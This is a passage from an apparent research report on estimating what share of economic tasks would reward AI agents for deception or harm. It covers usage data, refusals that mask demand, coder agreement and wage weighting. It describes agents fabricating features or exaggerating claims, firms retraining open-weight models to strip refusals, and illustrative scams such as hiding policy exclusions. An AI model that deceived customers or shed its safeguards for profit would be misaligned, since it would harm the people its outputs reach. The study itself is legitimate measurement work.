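The files could still be useful for studying deception. The index uses only their descriptions, but their instructions might, for example, tell an agent to mention refunds only if a customer asks. Because the files are public, an outside researcher could read them without a developer's permission. But the people who publish them are mostly technically sophisticated early adopters, and a firm that profits from misleading customers has little reason to publish how it does so. Such instructions are more likely to be in private configurations, which the study leaves out.

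Microsoft's study of conversations with its Copilot assistant (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) is closer in design to Anthropic's index. According to *Who Delegates to AI?*, studies of Copilot find that information work dominates, and Microsoft's study assesses work activities instead of individual tasks. Its labels may therefore omit the user's purpose, as O*NET's broader headings do. Copilot records also leave out people who chose another assistant.

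| Source | What it observes | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Conversations and API calls, matched to tasks | Users of other models, and companies that don't connect directly to Anthropic's API |
| *Who Delegates to AI?* | Descriptions of published agent configurations | Private configurations, non-English files and people who don't share code |
| Microsoft's Copilot study | Conversations, matched to work activities | Users of other assistants |

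All three also differ from a measure of what agents could do. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had language models rate how much of each O*NET task could be delegated to an agent. Their occupation scores correlated at 0.93 with an earlier measure of exposure to AI but only 0.69 with observed use. They note that use depends on prices, regulation and habit as much as on capability. There might therefore be few legal records because lawyers keep confidential work away from chatbots, rather than because agents can't do it.

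### What the instructions reveal

Coding the original conversations would settle some cases on which coders disagreed when they worked from task statements. For example, the accounting statement didn't show whether the accounts were for the owner or a lender. If a user writes "our bank wants to see these figures before it renews the loan", the coder knows they are for a lender. If the user adds "move the March losses somewhere they won't notice", the coder can also see the deceptive tactic.

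A researcher could ask the classifying model a few more questions about each work conversation. Who will read the output or be affected by it? Does the user stand to gain if that person believes something false? Did the user ask for a deceptive tactic, or did Claude suggest it? Did Claude comply, refuse or offer an honest alternative? Anthropic already produces its other measures by asking Claude about transcripts, so adding these questions would take it fairly little work. An outsider with only the published totals couldn't do it.

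The output labels would help find suitable conversations. Email drafts make up 7 per cent of work conversations in the June report, and 80 per cent of conversations that produce marketing content are for work. Most emails and advertisements are meant for someone other than the user, while database queries often aren't.

Whether the user or the agent thought of the tactic matters, especially as people give agents more freedom. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation producing a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session doing so had a single human prompt. A coder reading the longer conversation can see whether the user asked for an exaggerated claim. When there is only one prompt, any exaggeration is more likely to be the agent's own choice, and counting such choices measures the agent's propensity to deceive.

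A user's request is a different kind of evidence. If hundreds of landlords ask for help inventing cleaning charges, they presumably expect to make money from it, and they may know their tenants better than a coder does. They could still be wrong, just as the simulated merchants were wrong to keep fabricating features after this had started to reduce their sales.

### What happens after the conversation

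A conversation record doesn't show whether deception or harm helped the user unless the user comes back and reports it. For example, if an insurance agency has Claude write an email that hides a policy's flood exclusion, the record doesn't show whether the agency sent it, whether the customer bought the policy, or whether she sued after her house flooded three years later. So it remains unknown how much performance an agent loses by avoiding deception or harm.

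Anthropic records whether a conversation succeeded, but Claude judges this from the transcript. Claude could count a well-written misleading email as a success even if it later ruined the firm's reputation, or a refusal as a failure even if an honest email would have made more money. Comparing success rates between honest and deceptive requests would therefore mostly show whether users got the text they wanted.

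In its survey, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions, using privacy-preserving methods. It could learn more through a similar follow-up, asking users about revenue, cancellations and complaints a few months after a negotiation or sale. People who had deceived someone might not answer honestly, though, and many wouldn't know whether the customer had found out. Company records of refunds and lawsuits would be more reliable, but linking them to AI conversations would require the firms' cooperation.

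### How restraint can hide the demand for deception

Another problem with records from a single developer is that the developer's standards affect what they contain. If its model refuses to write threatening letters, the records will include few of them. Its usage policy may keep some businesses from becoming customers, and users who have been refused once may take their next such request to a rival. Others will disguise what they want, for example by asking for "a shorter summary without section 4" when section 4 contains the exclusions.

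An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose insurance agents make 1,000 requests for sales help, 100 of them for help hiding a policy exclusion. Of the 900 honest requests, a strict developer receives 270 and a permissive developer receives 630. The strict developer receives only 10 of the 100 requests for help hiding an exclusion, because most agents who want such help go elsewhere, and its model fulfils 2. The permissive developer receives the other 90, and its model fulfils 81.

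| Developer | All requests | Requests to hide an exclusion | Fulfilled | Requested, as share of all | Fulfilled, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 280 | 10 | 2 | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Permissive | 720 | 90 | 81 | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 10.0% | 8.3% |

A researcher who counted deceptive outputs in the strict developer's data would report 0.7 per cent, although 10 per cent of requests in the market were for deception. Counting requests instead of outputs removes the effect of refusals and raises the figure to 3.6 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from users choosing a different developer, which the strict developer's records would not show, however carefully they were coded. Neither developer's records would include requests that people never make because they expect every model to refuse.

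Coders can also overcount deception. A user who rephrases a refused request five times leaves six requests for one deception. Safety researchers may pose as fraudsters to test a model, and novelists ask for convincing lies that no real customer will read. Coders would need to count people or projects instead of messages, and to exclude tests and fiction where they can recognise them.

### Comparing providers and open-weight models

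If several developers analyzed their own records using the same questions, they could share totals without sharing conversations. They should compare use within narrow tasks, because one developer may have more programmers among its users and another more sales staff. Anthropic used this approach in its March report to compare new and experienced users making the same kind of request. Applied to insurance sales, it would show whether users of different models ask for deception equally often and whether the models comply equally often. If users ask at similar rates but the models comply at different rates, that would point to the models' restraint. If users ask at different rates, that would suggest that they choose a provider partly for what it permits, or that they have learned what not to ask.

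Changes over time could be even more informative. Suppose a developer releases a model that refuses to write misleading debt collection letters, and debt collectors' use of it falls by a third within a month while bookkeepers' use stays the same. That would suggest that collectors valued what the new model refused to do. Daily sampling makes it easier to tell when such a fall began. The developer would need to check whether the model had also started refusing to write lawful letters, since collectors might leave for that reason alone. Rival developers' records would show whether the collectors had switched to another model or gone back to writing their own letters.

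Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to observe but have fewer restrictions. A firm can retrain one to remove its refusals and run it on its own computers, where no provider sees the conversations. Companies that host open-weight models may have records, and volunteers could donate theirs. A high rate of deceptive requests in these records would not be typical of the whole economy, because some people choose these models to avoid refusals, and others for privacy or cost.

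Researchers could also use open-weight models to measure payoffs, which the conversations leave out. To keep the tasks realistic, they could take common requests from the coded records, such as replying to a tenant who disputes a charge. They could then give each request to a constrained and an unconstrained copy of the same model, with simulated or consenting human counterparts.

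## How far coders agree, and how errors distort the result

Whoever codes the full O*NET list will have to show that other coders would reach much the same result. Two of the eight statements coded earlier had disputed codes. Researchers usually check agreement by having two coders code the same tasks separately and counting how often they agree, but this count can make poor agreement look good.

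### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders decide, for each of 100 tasks, whether deception or harm would raise an agent's performance. Both say yes to 5 tasks and both say no to 85. They disagree on the other 10, and each coder says yes to 5 of those.

The coders agree on 90 per cent of tasks. But each says yes to only 10 tasks, so they would agree on most of the list even if they had picked those 10 at random. By chance alone, they would both say yes to 1 per cent of tasks (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

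κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of tasks on which the coders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each coder had said yes to half the tasks and they had still agreed on 90 per cent, kappa would have been 0.80. It's lower here because the category is rare and most of the agreement is on tasks that almost anyone would reject. When one coder says yes, the other agrees only half the time.

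Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the share of tasks on which the two answers differ, and De is the share expected if the answers were paired at random. The coders gave 200 answers, 20 of them yes, so two answers drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (20/200) × (180/199), or 0.181. Do is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or 0.45. Alpha is almost the same as kappa here, but it also works with more than two coders and with missing answers.

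Both measures have versions for ordered codes, such as the scheme's scale from 0 to 3. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 0 against a 1. This can understate the disagreements that matter most when counting affected tasks. If tasks coded 2 or 3 count as affected, a disagreement between 1 and 2 changes whether a task is counted, yet it gets the smallest weight.

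Simple percentages can overstate how far coders agree. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-4o re-rate 370 of the risk scenarios that Gemini 3 Flash had already rated. The two models rarely gave the same score out of five, but when the scores were grouped into positive, neutral and negative, they agreed about the plausibility of 98.9 per cent of scenarios. Gemini's average plausibility score was 4.81, so nearly all its ratings were positive. A second judge that rated every scenario plausible without reading it would probably have agreed with Gemini more than 90 per cent of the time.

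Low agreement doesn't always make the total wrong. The two coders above would both report that 10 per cent of tasks are affected, even though their lists only half overlap.

### The Agent Delegability Index

Coders can agree fairly well about individual tasks and still report very different totals. This happened in the nearest methodological precedent, the Agent Delegability Index, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published in October 2026. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated how much of each task an agent could take over, for all 18,796 task statements in an earlier O*NET release. The index doesn't measure misconduct, so its scores can't show where deception would improve an agent's performance.

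The models chose one of four levels for each task.

| Level | What an agent can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing substantial |
| 1 | Help at each step while a person does the task |
| 2 | Complete substantial parts alone, though a person must do an essential step or check and correct the work |
| 3 | Complete the whole task as well as a competent worker |

They also estimated how long the task takes a person and what share of that time an agent could take over. They separately flagged four barriers to delegation: physical presence, legal accountability, trust, and access to systems or places. The rubric (the written rating instructions) includes no example tasks, because an example might influence the ratings of similar tasks.

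Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño froze the rubric before the main run. They registered a digital fingerprint of the file, and their scoring program would not start if the file no longer matched it. This prevents researchers from rewording the instructions after seeing the results. Coding tasks for misconduct needs the same protection, because moving the threshold for a "yes" can change the share of affected tasks severalfold.

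Sonnet and Haiku gave the same level for about two thirds of tasks, and their ratings had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.77. Haiku tended to give higher ratings. By its ratings, 51.4 per cent of the world's working time goes on tasks at level 2 or above, compared with 35.3 per cent by Sonnet's. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because when each model rated 100 tasks a second time, kappa between its two sets of ratings was 0.97 for Sonnet and 0.88 for Haiku.

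The published figure, 35.2 per cent, is almost the same as Sonnet's because Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower rating whenever the models disagreed. Applied to misconduct, that rule would count every disputed task as one where deception or harm would not improve an agent's performance. A researcher who adopted it should present the result as a low estimate and publish each coder's total beside it.

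Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also compared the models with people. A group led by Jiménez Londoño, with help from student raters, rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. Their ratings agreed with the models' combined rating at a kappa of 0.85, but this is weaker support than it appears. The researchers originally planned to have three people rate the same 1,500 tasks, but dropped that plan to save time and money. Because Jiménez Londoño helped create the index, the raters may have shared his understanding of the question. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so we can't calculate how far the people agreed with one another. Without that figure, it's hard to know whether a second person would have matched the group's ratings about as well as the models did.

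The human coders put 45.7 per cent of the 300 tasks at level 2 or above, compared with 36.7 per cent for the combined model rating. Shares like these are the kind of figure that headlines report, and they differed by nine percentage points even with a kappa of 0.85.

Two tests of how to prompt the models may offer the most useful lessons for anyone coding misconduct. In the first, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had the models rate 25 tasks at a time. These ratings agreed with ratings of single tasks at a kappa of only 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.56 for Haiku, so the researchers used one task per request in the main run. A model may judge each task in a batch partly by comparison with the others, so a debt collection task might look worse among 24 bookkeeping tasks than among 24 sales tasks.

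In the second test, they replaced a neutral opening instruction with the software's default one, which describes the model as a coding agent with tools. The mean level rose from 1.33 to 1.64, although the tasks and rubric were the same. On a larger set of 1,500 tasks, Haiku's mean barely changed, but Sonnet's rose from 1.04 to 1.53, and the share of tasks it rated level 2 or above from 37.6 to 56.8 per cent. Sonnet's agreement with the human rating fell from 0.85 to 0.61. A model told it is a fraud investigator might similarly judge deception profitable in more tasks than one told it is a careers adviser. Researchers should therefore publish the whole prompt, including any role it gives the model, as part of the coding scheme.

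### How totals vary between models

Using a language model to code job tasks became common after Eloundou and colleagues published *GPTs are GPTs* in 2023. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), they used both human and model judges to decide whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without reducing quality. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 66 per cent of 2,087 work activities, and that small changes to the prompt altered its ratings.

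Newer models don't agree much better when they use the same rubric. Yin, Vu and Persico, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave it to three leading models and found agreement as low as 57 per cent. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another. The choice of model also affected conclusions about the economy: county-level estimates of AI's effect on the labour market changed from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. Accountants, whose records were among the hardest statements to code for misconduct, also divided the models in this work. Claude 4.5 rated them highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

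Henseke and colleagues tested nine models on 44 kinds of work activity in each of 25 groups of British occupations. The models ranked the combinations fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 for exposure ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending only on the model. Henseke and colleagues therefore used ranks in the rest of their analysis, but ranks can't show what share of work rewards dishonesty.

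They also measured which changes to the process altered the rankings most. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that the change left the order unchanged.

| What changed | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Developer | 0.756 |
| Model version, Google | 0.745 |

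Running the same model twice is a weak test of coder agreement because it leaves out the largest sources of disagreement. A better panel would include models from several developers and generations.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports much closer agreement. The researchers asked three models how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each of 17,951 tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the system practises and receives a score for its results. The models first decided whether each task needed a physical body. Tasks that did scored zero, and the models rated the rest on eight features, such as how easy the result was to verify. The models' task scores correlated at 0.868 to 0.898, and their average scores for occupations were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100.

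Asking eight specific questions and averaging the answers may well be more reliable than asking one broad question. But much of the correlation probably comes from the easy first step of deciding whether a task needs a body. The main model gave zero to 43.9 per cent of tasks, and pairs of models agreed on this step for 93.6 to 95.3 per cent of them. If each model rejected about the same share, that step alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.87 to 0.90, even if every remaining task received an identical score. Agreement about misconduct could be inflated for the same reason, since all coders would give a 0 to thousands of tasks such as laying bricks. Researchers should also report agreement on only the tasks where an agent deals with a counterpart.

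### Disagreement about right and wrong

Some disagreement would remain even if every coder knew all the facts. Two coders might agree that Zach, the packaging machine salesman, would get a higher price by inventing interested customers, but disagree about whether an agent should be free to do so. If the coding question is whether an unethical agent would do better, each coder has to apply their own standard of ethics, and a low kappa could reflect carelessness, missing facts or different moral views.

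The coding scheme avoids much of this by naming the standard coders must apply. A coder who thinks business bluffing is harmless can still say that it breaks a strict honesty rule. Coders may interpret the rule differently. They might disagree, for example, about whether a letter creates a false belief if it mentions the right to appeal only in small print. More examples and clearer wording can reduce these disagreements, but they won't make people agree on which rule an agent should follow.

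A researcher can separate moral disagreement from error and unclear rules by having coders judge a sample of tasks twice, with a written scenario that gives the same facts each time. Coders apply their own idea of acceptable conduct in the first round and a shared standard in the second. Suppose two coders disagree on 18 of 100 tasks in the first round and 8 in the second. Those 8 disagreements come from error or unclear rules, and the researcher should report the kappa for the second round and try to improve it. Most of the other 10 probably reflect moral disagreement, although practice could explain a few.

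When coders disagree about which moral standard agents should meet, the researcher should report a separate total for each standard, because an average would not describe the result under any of them. For example, the researcher could report that 12 per cent of tasks are affected if agents need only obey the law and 22 per cent if they must never create a false belief, and add how many coders preferred each standard.

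Studies of AI exposure face a similar choice. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven models rate every O*NET task by whether AI could halve the time it takes. For some tasks, AI would need software or connections between systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have to decide how much credit to give those tasks. With half credit, the version of their index adjusted to match actual use of Claude counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do, but it counts more if only tasks that AI can already speed up directly are included. Mouchel et al. call this "a choice that no data can settle" and report their main results for every weight from 0 to 1.

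There seems to be little direct evidence on how far people agree about the ethics of particular work tasks, but a survey by Ranjit and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Workers answered questions about many aspects of their tasks, and GPT-4o answered the same questions in the role of a worker. The model's ratings differed from people's by two or more points out of five in only 0.87 per cent of cases overall. The rate was highest, at 2.92 per cent, for a group of questions that covered moral judgement along with empathy, creativity and leadership. But the moral question was whether a task requires ethical judgement, which is easier to agree on than what the right judgement would be.

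High agreement may also depend on who the coders are. Five AI honesty researchers might agree almost completely that a negotiator's bluff is deceptive and unacceptable, while five experienced car dealers might agree just as completely that it is fine. A study that recruited only one of these groups would report a high kappa and miss the disagreement between the two groups.

### False positives in a rare category

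Errors of fact need different treatment, because even a fairly accurate coder can greatly overestimate how common a rare category is. Two rates describe a coder's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of affected tasks that the coder marks yes, and specificity, the share of unaffected tasks that the coder marks no.

Suppose deception or harm would raise performance on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a coder has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. The coder correctly marks 80 of the 100 affected tasks but also wrongly marks 90 of the other 900. More than half of the 170 marked tasks are therefore errors, and the coded share is 17 per cent although the true prevalence is 10 per cent.

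If T is the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

coded share = Se × T + (1 − Sp) × (1 − T)

The effect depends on how common the category is. With the same coder, the results would be as follows.

| True prevalence | Coded share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 45.0% |

A coder who wrongly flags 10 per cent of unaffected tasks and misses 20 per cent of affected ones would report that 10 per cent of tasks are affected even if none were. If more than a third of tasks are truly affected, the coder misses more tasks than they wrongly flag, so the reported share is too low.

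If the two error rates are known, solving the equation for T recovers the true figure:

T = (coded share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07/0.70, or 10 per cent. The method corrects the total but doesn't show which of the 170 tasks are misclassified.

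### Finding the error rates

Researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having experts code a small sample of the tasks more carefully than anyone could code the whole list. For claims adjusting, the experts might be a former adjuster and an insurance regulator. They would discuss each task, look up complaint and enforcement records, and agree on a code without seeing the model's answer. The researchers would then treat the experts' codes as correct and count the model's errors.

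A small sample can leave the corrected share very uncertain. If experts code 200 randomly chosen tasks and 10 per cent are affected, the sample contains about 20 affected tasks. Suppose the model correctly marks 16 of those 20 and correctly rejects 162 of the other 180. Its estimated sensitivity is 80 per cent and its estimated specificity is 90 per cent, but the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 94 per cent. If the coded share is 17 per cent and sensitivity is held at 80 per cent, that range puts the corrected share anywhere from 3 to 15 per cent. Sensitivity is even less certain, because it is estimated from only 20 tasks.

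It's more efficient to sample the model's yes and no codes separately. Suppose experts check 200 of each. They confirm 94 of the yes codes, or 47 per cent, and find 5 affected tasks among the no codes, or 2.5 per cent. The estimated prevalence is

0.17 × 0.47 + 0.83 × 0.025 = 0.10

with a margin of error of about two percentage points. These two percentages apply only to the list from which the researcher drew the sample, because filtering out physical work, for example, would change both.

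Error rates may also differ between kinds of work. A model could be good at detecting dishonest sales tactics but often miss ways a purchasing agent might mislead suppliers. An average correction could then give a reasonable total for the economy but misleading totals for sales and purchasing, so the expert sample should be large enough to check the main occupational groups separately.

### Reluctant models and leading prompts

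Language models may consistently underestimate how much deception or harm could raise an agent's performance, because developers train many of them to be honest and to refuse to help with fraud. When a researcher asks such a model how an agent could profit by misleading a debtor, it may refuse, describe only lawful persuasion, or answer that honesty works better in the long run. If the researcher records refusals as 0, the tasks with the most harmful tactics could disappear from the total. Refusals should count as missing data, and a person or another model should code those tasks.

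Such reluctance might help explain why La Malfa and colleagues found only eight manipulative scenarios, but so might their prompt, which asked for risks.

Asking a model for a profitable lie can cause the opposite error, because a cooperative model may invent one where none exists. The table uses hypothetical error rates to show how much the prompt could affect the result when the true prevalence is 10 per cent.

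| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Coded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 99% | 4.9% |
| Neutral | 80% | 90% | 17.0% |
| Leading | 95% | 70% | 36.5% |

One model could thus flag anything from a twentieth to more than a third of tasks. Correcting with the right error rates returns all three figures to 10 per cent. Researchers can therefore check the rates by running a cautious and a leading prompt on the same tasks and correcting each result with the same expert sample. If the corrected shares still differ by more than sampling error, at least one set of error rates doesn't apply to the whole list.

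Researchers can also reduce the bias before correcting for it. They can prompt the model to estimate what an honest agent would earn, then what a dishonest one would earn, and have a program compare the two, so that the model never has to recommend dishonesty. Coding the same tasks with an open-weight model before and after removing its refusals could show how many yes codes its tendency to refuse had suppressed, although removing refusals may also make a model more likely to invent tactics. The panel should include models from several developers, partly because a company that trains its models to be honest has a commercial interest in finding that honesty lowers performance only slightly.

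### Why agreement does not show validity

If two coders each have 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity and make their mistakes independently, their kappa in the 10 per cent example is only 0.31, but it rises to 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. In both cases, each coder still labels 17 per cent of tasks positive. A researcher who raises kappa by choosing two similar models, or by training human coders until they think alike, may therefore become more confident in the results without reducing the errors.

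Henseke and colleagues treat each rating as the sum of the true value, an error common to all raters, an error particular to that rater, and random variation. Averaging the ratings from their nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96 by reducing the last two parts, but it can't reduce the common error or show how large it is. The researchers suspect that models may share beliefs about AI from their training texts. Models could share beliefs about dishonesty in the same way. Their training texts presumably include many stories about crooked car dealers and far fewer about purchasing managers who exaggerate their orders, so the models might all overrate dishonesty in the first job and overlook it in the second.

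Ranjit and colleagues found that adding a rater can increase measured agreement even if the added ratings are unrelated to the tasks. Among the workers they surveyed, the average intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was 0.634. It rose by 0.108 when they added GPT-4o's ratings, and by 0.079 when they shuffled those ratings across tasks. Nearly three quarters of the increase could therefore have come from ratings unrelated to the tasks. The rest was statistically significant, which suggests that GPT-4o's ratings tracked the workers' views to some extent.

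Expert codes have a milder form of the same weakness, because experts can also share a mistaken belief. Many might assume that hiding a policy exclusion increases an agency's profit because they have seen it increase sales but haven't followed the cancellations and lawsuits. Researchers could test such beliefs by running constrained and unconstrained agents on perhaps 50 tasks coded yes and 50 coded no. If the unconstrained agents did no better than the constrained ones on tasks that every coder had marked yes, the coders would have agreed on a mistake.

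## Weighting tasks by economic value

To estimate what share of the economy the coded tasks make up, a researcher has to give each task a weight. A plain count of task statements, even if perfectly coded, doesn't show how much paid work the tasks involve. It gives a statement about running a casino the same weight as one about taking orders at a counter, although the United States had 5,030 gambling managers and 3.9 million fast food and counter workers in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

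### From task ratings to the wage bill

The first step is to weight tasks within each occupation. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño do this with O\*NET's ratings. They multiply a task's average importance, I, which runs from 1 to 5, by its average frequency category, F, which runs from 1 to 7, and divide by the total for the occupation:

w = (I × F) / (sum of I × F over all the occupation's tasks)

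The task weights w in each occupation add up to 1. Let a be the total weight of the affected tasks, which are those coded 2 or 3. If half of an occupation's weight is on affected tasks, a is 0.5.

The second step takes account of how many people do each job. If E is employment in an occupation, then

share by employment = (sum of E × a) / (sum of E)

The third step adds pay. If M is average annual pay, E × M is the occupation's wage bill, and

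share by wage bill = (sum of E × M × a) / (sum of E × M)

The first step is the crudest because it treats O\*NET's frequency numbers as quantities, when they are labels for survey answers. A task that people do hourly gets seven times the weight of an equally important one that they do once a year, but somebody who works 2,000 hours a year would do the hourly task about 2,000 times as often. Multiplying how many times a year a task is done by the minutes it takes would give actual hours, but Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño warn that their models' estimates of the minutes are guesses, not measurements.

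The second and third steps are complicated because the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports on about 830 occupations, fewer than O\*NET describes. It has figures for occupations such as registered nurses and logisticians, but not for the acute care nurses and logistics analysts whose tasks appear in the coded examples above. A researcher could divide an official occupation's employment equally among the O\*NET titles that share it. *Who Delegates to AI?* keeps only O\*NET's base occupations, which is simpler but would exclude those nurses' and analysts' tasks.

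### A worked example with four occupations

This example uses real employment and pay figures from May 2025, but the numbers of statements, their ratings and their codes are invented. Every statement has an importance of 4. Unaffected statements have a frequency of 4, while affected statements have a frequency of 6 for sales managers and claims adjusters, 3 for fast food workers and 2 for nurses.

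| Occupation | Employment | Mean annual pay | Wage bill | Affected statements | Affected share of the job (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales managers | 637,080 | $164,350 | $104.7 billion | 8 of 20 | 50% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 324,230 | $80,470 | $26.1 billion | 10 of 20 | 60% |
| Registered nurses | 3.4 million | $101,420 | $344.8 billion | 1 of 25 | 2% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.9 million | $32,150 | $125.4 billion | 1 of 15 | 5% |

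For claims adjusters, each affected statement scores 4 × 6 = 24 points and each of the others scores 4 × 4 = 16. The ten affected statements therefore account for 240 of the 400 points, or 60 per cent. The same codes give three different totals for the four occupations together.

| Method | Affected share |
|---|---|
| Count of statements | 25.0% |
| Employment | 9.4% |
| Wage bill | 13.5% |

Counting task statements gives the highest share because nurses and fast food workers account for half the statements but 88 per cent of the jobs, and deception seldom helps in either occupation. Weighting by the wage bill instead of jobs raises the share, since a sales manager earns about five times as much as a fast food worker. The order could change if the tasks were coded differently. For example, weighting by pay would lower the share if deception helped mostly in fast food work and seldom in sales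 management.

These weights also determine how much a coding error changes the total. If the coders underestimate the nurses' affected share by ten points, the total weighted by wage bill is 5.7 points too low. The same error for claims adjusters lowers the total by only 0.4 points. A researcher with a limited budget for expert checks should spend much of it on large, well-paid occupations, even those that look harmless.

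The wage bill is approximate. The Bureau counts part-time workers as full jobs but bases annual pay on a full year of 2,080 hours, so multiplying jobs by annual pay overstates what part-timers earn. If fast food workers average 25 hours a week, their wage bill is about $78 billion, not $125 billion, and the affected share of all four wage bills rises to 14.2 per cent.

A larger gap is that the survey excludes the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms. Many estate agents and independent insurance brokers work for themselves and keep any income from misleading sales pitches. Leaving them out probably makes the affected share too low.

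### What wages leave out

Wages measure what employers pay for work, and the gain from deception can be far larger than that. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, values each task by multiplying the hours an expert needs by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The tasks take seven hours on average. At $70 an hour, a seven-hour legal brief would be valued at $490, even if a $5 million claim depended on it. If a misleading account of an earlier case raised the chance of winning by one percentage point, the client would gain $50,000 on average before any penalty, about a hundred times the brief's assigned value.

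The frequency rating further underweights high-stakes tasks, because many of them are rare. A purchasing manager may renegotiate the largest supply contract once a year and approve small orders every day. The yearly negotiation then gets at most a fifth of the weight of the daily approvals, even though a successful bluff in that negotiation might be worth more than everything the manager could gain on small orders.

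Some pay reflects the size of deals. The Bureau's figures include commissions and production bonuses, so an insurance agent who sells expensive policies has a larger weight than one who sells cheap ones. But a commission is a small part of the price, and most buyers, lawyers and claims adjusters don't receive one.

Wages also leave out the profit, rent and interest that owners receive as capital income. Five employees of a lettings company might manage 2,000 flats. If their AI agents invent cleaning charges, the amount they can take depends on the number of tenants, and the money goes to the landlords. Similarly, at a firm that trades its own capital, a few traders with salaries that are modest for their trade can move billions of dollars.

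Weighting by wage bill also leaves out harm to other people. A gas safety check is weighted at about an hour's pay, although skipping it could kill a tenant. This omission matters little when predicting whether competition will favour unscrupulous agents, since a landlord whom nobody holds responsible for an accident doesn't have to pay for it. But it is a serious problem when deciding how strict the standard should be. A researcher could keep a separate total for tasks with the H flag and weight those by the number of people at risk.

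The price of work will fall once agents do it. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested cost 90.4 to 96.2 per cent less than people, though their work was worse. If agents took over all claims adjusting at 5 per cent of today's cost, spending on it would fall from $26.1 billion to about $1.3 billion, but insurers would settle the same number of claims and claimants would have just as much to lose. A researcher who weighted tasks by spending on agents would wrongly conclude that claims adjusting hardly mattered any more.

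Cheap labour can also increase the amount of work done. A human debt collector has no reason to spend an hour pursuing $20, but an agent might. If the price of a call fell by 95 per cent and the number of calls rose tenfold, spending would halve while ten times as many debtors heard from a collector. Today's wage bill is therefore a poor guide to how many people agents will eventually deal with, though it is a reasonable guide to the size of existing work.

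### Weights based on AI use and on what agents can do

One response is to give more weight to the work that AI systems already do. Weights from the Anthropic Economic Index would put roughly 30 per cent of the total on software, where a customer can often run the program to see whether it works. These weights might suit somebody who wants to know how restraint affects Anthropic's present business, but they would be of little use for studying estate agents.

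Weights based on published agent configurations would shift in a different direction. *Who Delegates to AI?* finds that an occupation's match to these files rises with pay among jobs that need a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among jobs that need a master's degree or more. These weights would count well-paid lawyers for less than their wage bill suggests. The study also describes its scores as meaningful only for comparing occupations, not on an absolute scale. Using the scores directly as weights would give the lowest-scoring occupation, oral surgeons, more than a fifth of the weight of the highest-scoring, computer programmers. That is surely far more than oral surgeons' share of the work that people give to agents.

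Feasibility weights instead multiply each task's wage weight by the share of the task that an agent could do. In the four-occupation example, suppose agents could do 80 per cent of a sales manager's work, 60 per cent of a claims adjuster's, 30 per cent of a nurse's and 15 per cent of a fast food worker's. If deception helps equally often in the part that agents can do and the part they can't, the affected share rises from 13.5 to 24.5 per cent with no change to the codes. It rises because most of the harmless work in the example is physical, and feasibility weights remove much of it.

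The assumption in that calculation may be wrong. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's trust barrier covers tasks that depend on in-person trust, care or persuasion. Their models flagged this barrier in 51.6 per cent of managers' work by weight, 50.2 per cent of professionals' work and only 18.0 per cent of clerical work. Deception is also likely to be profitable in tasks that depend on persuasion, so agents may take over the harmless part of many jobs first. Contact centre salespersons are one exception, because agents can do 43.1 per cent of their work from start to finish, among the highest shares of any occupation.

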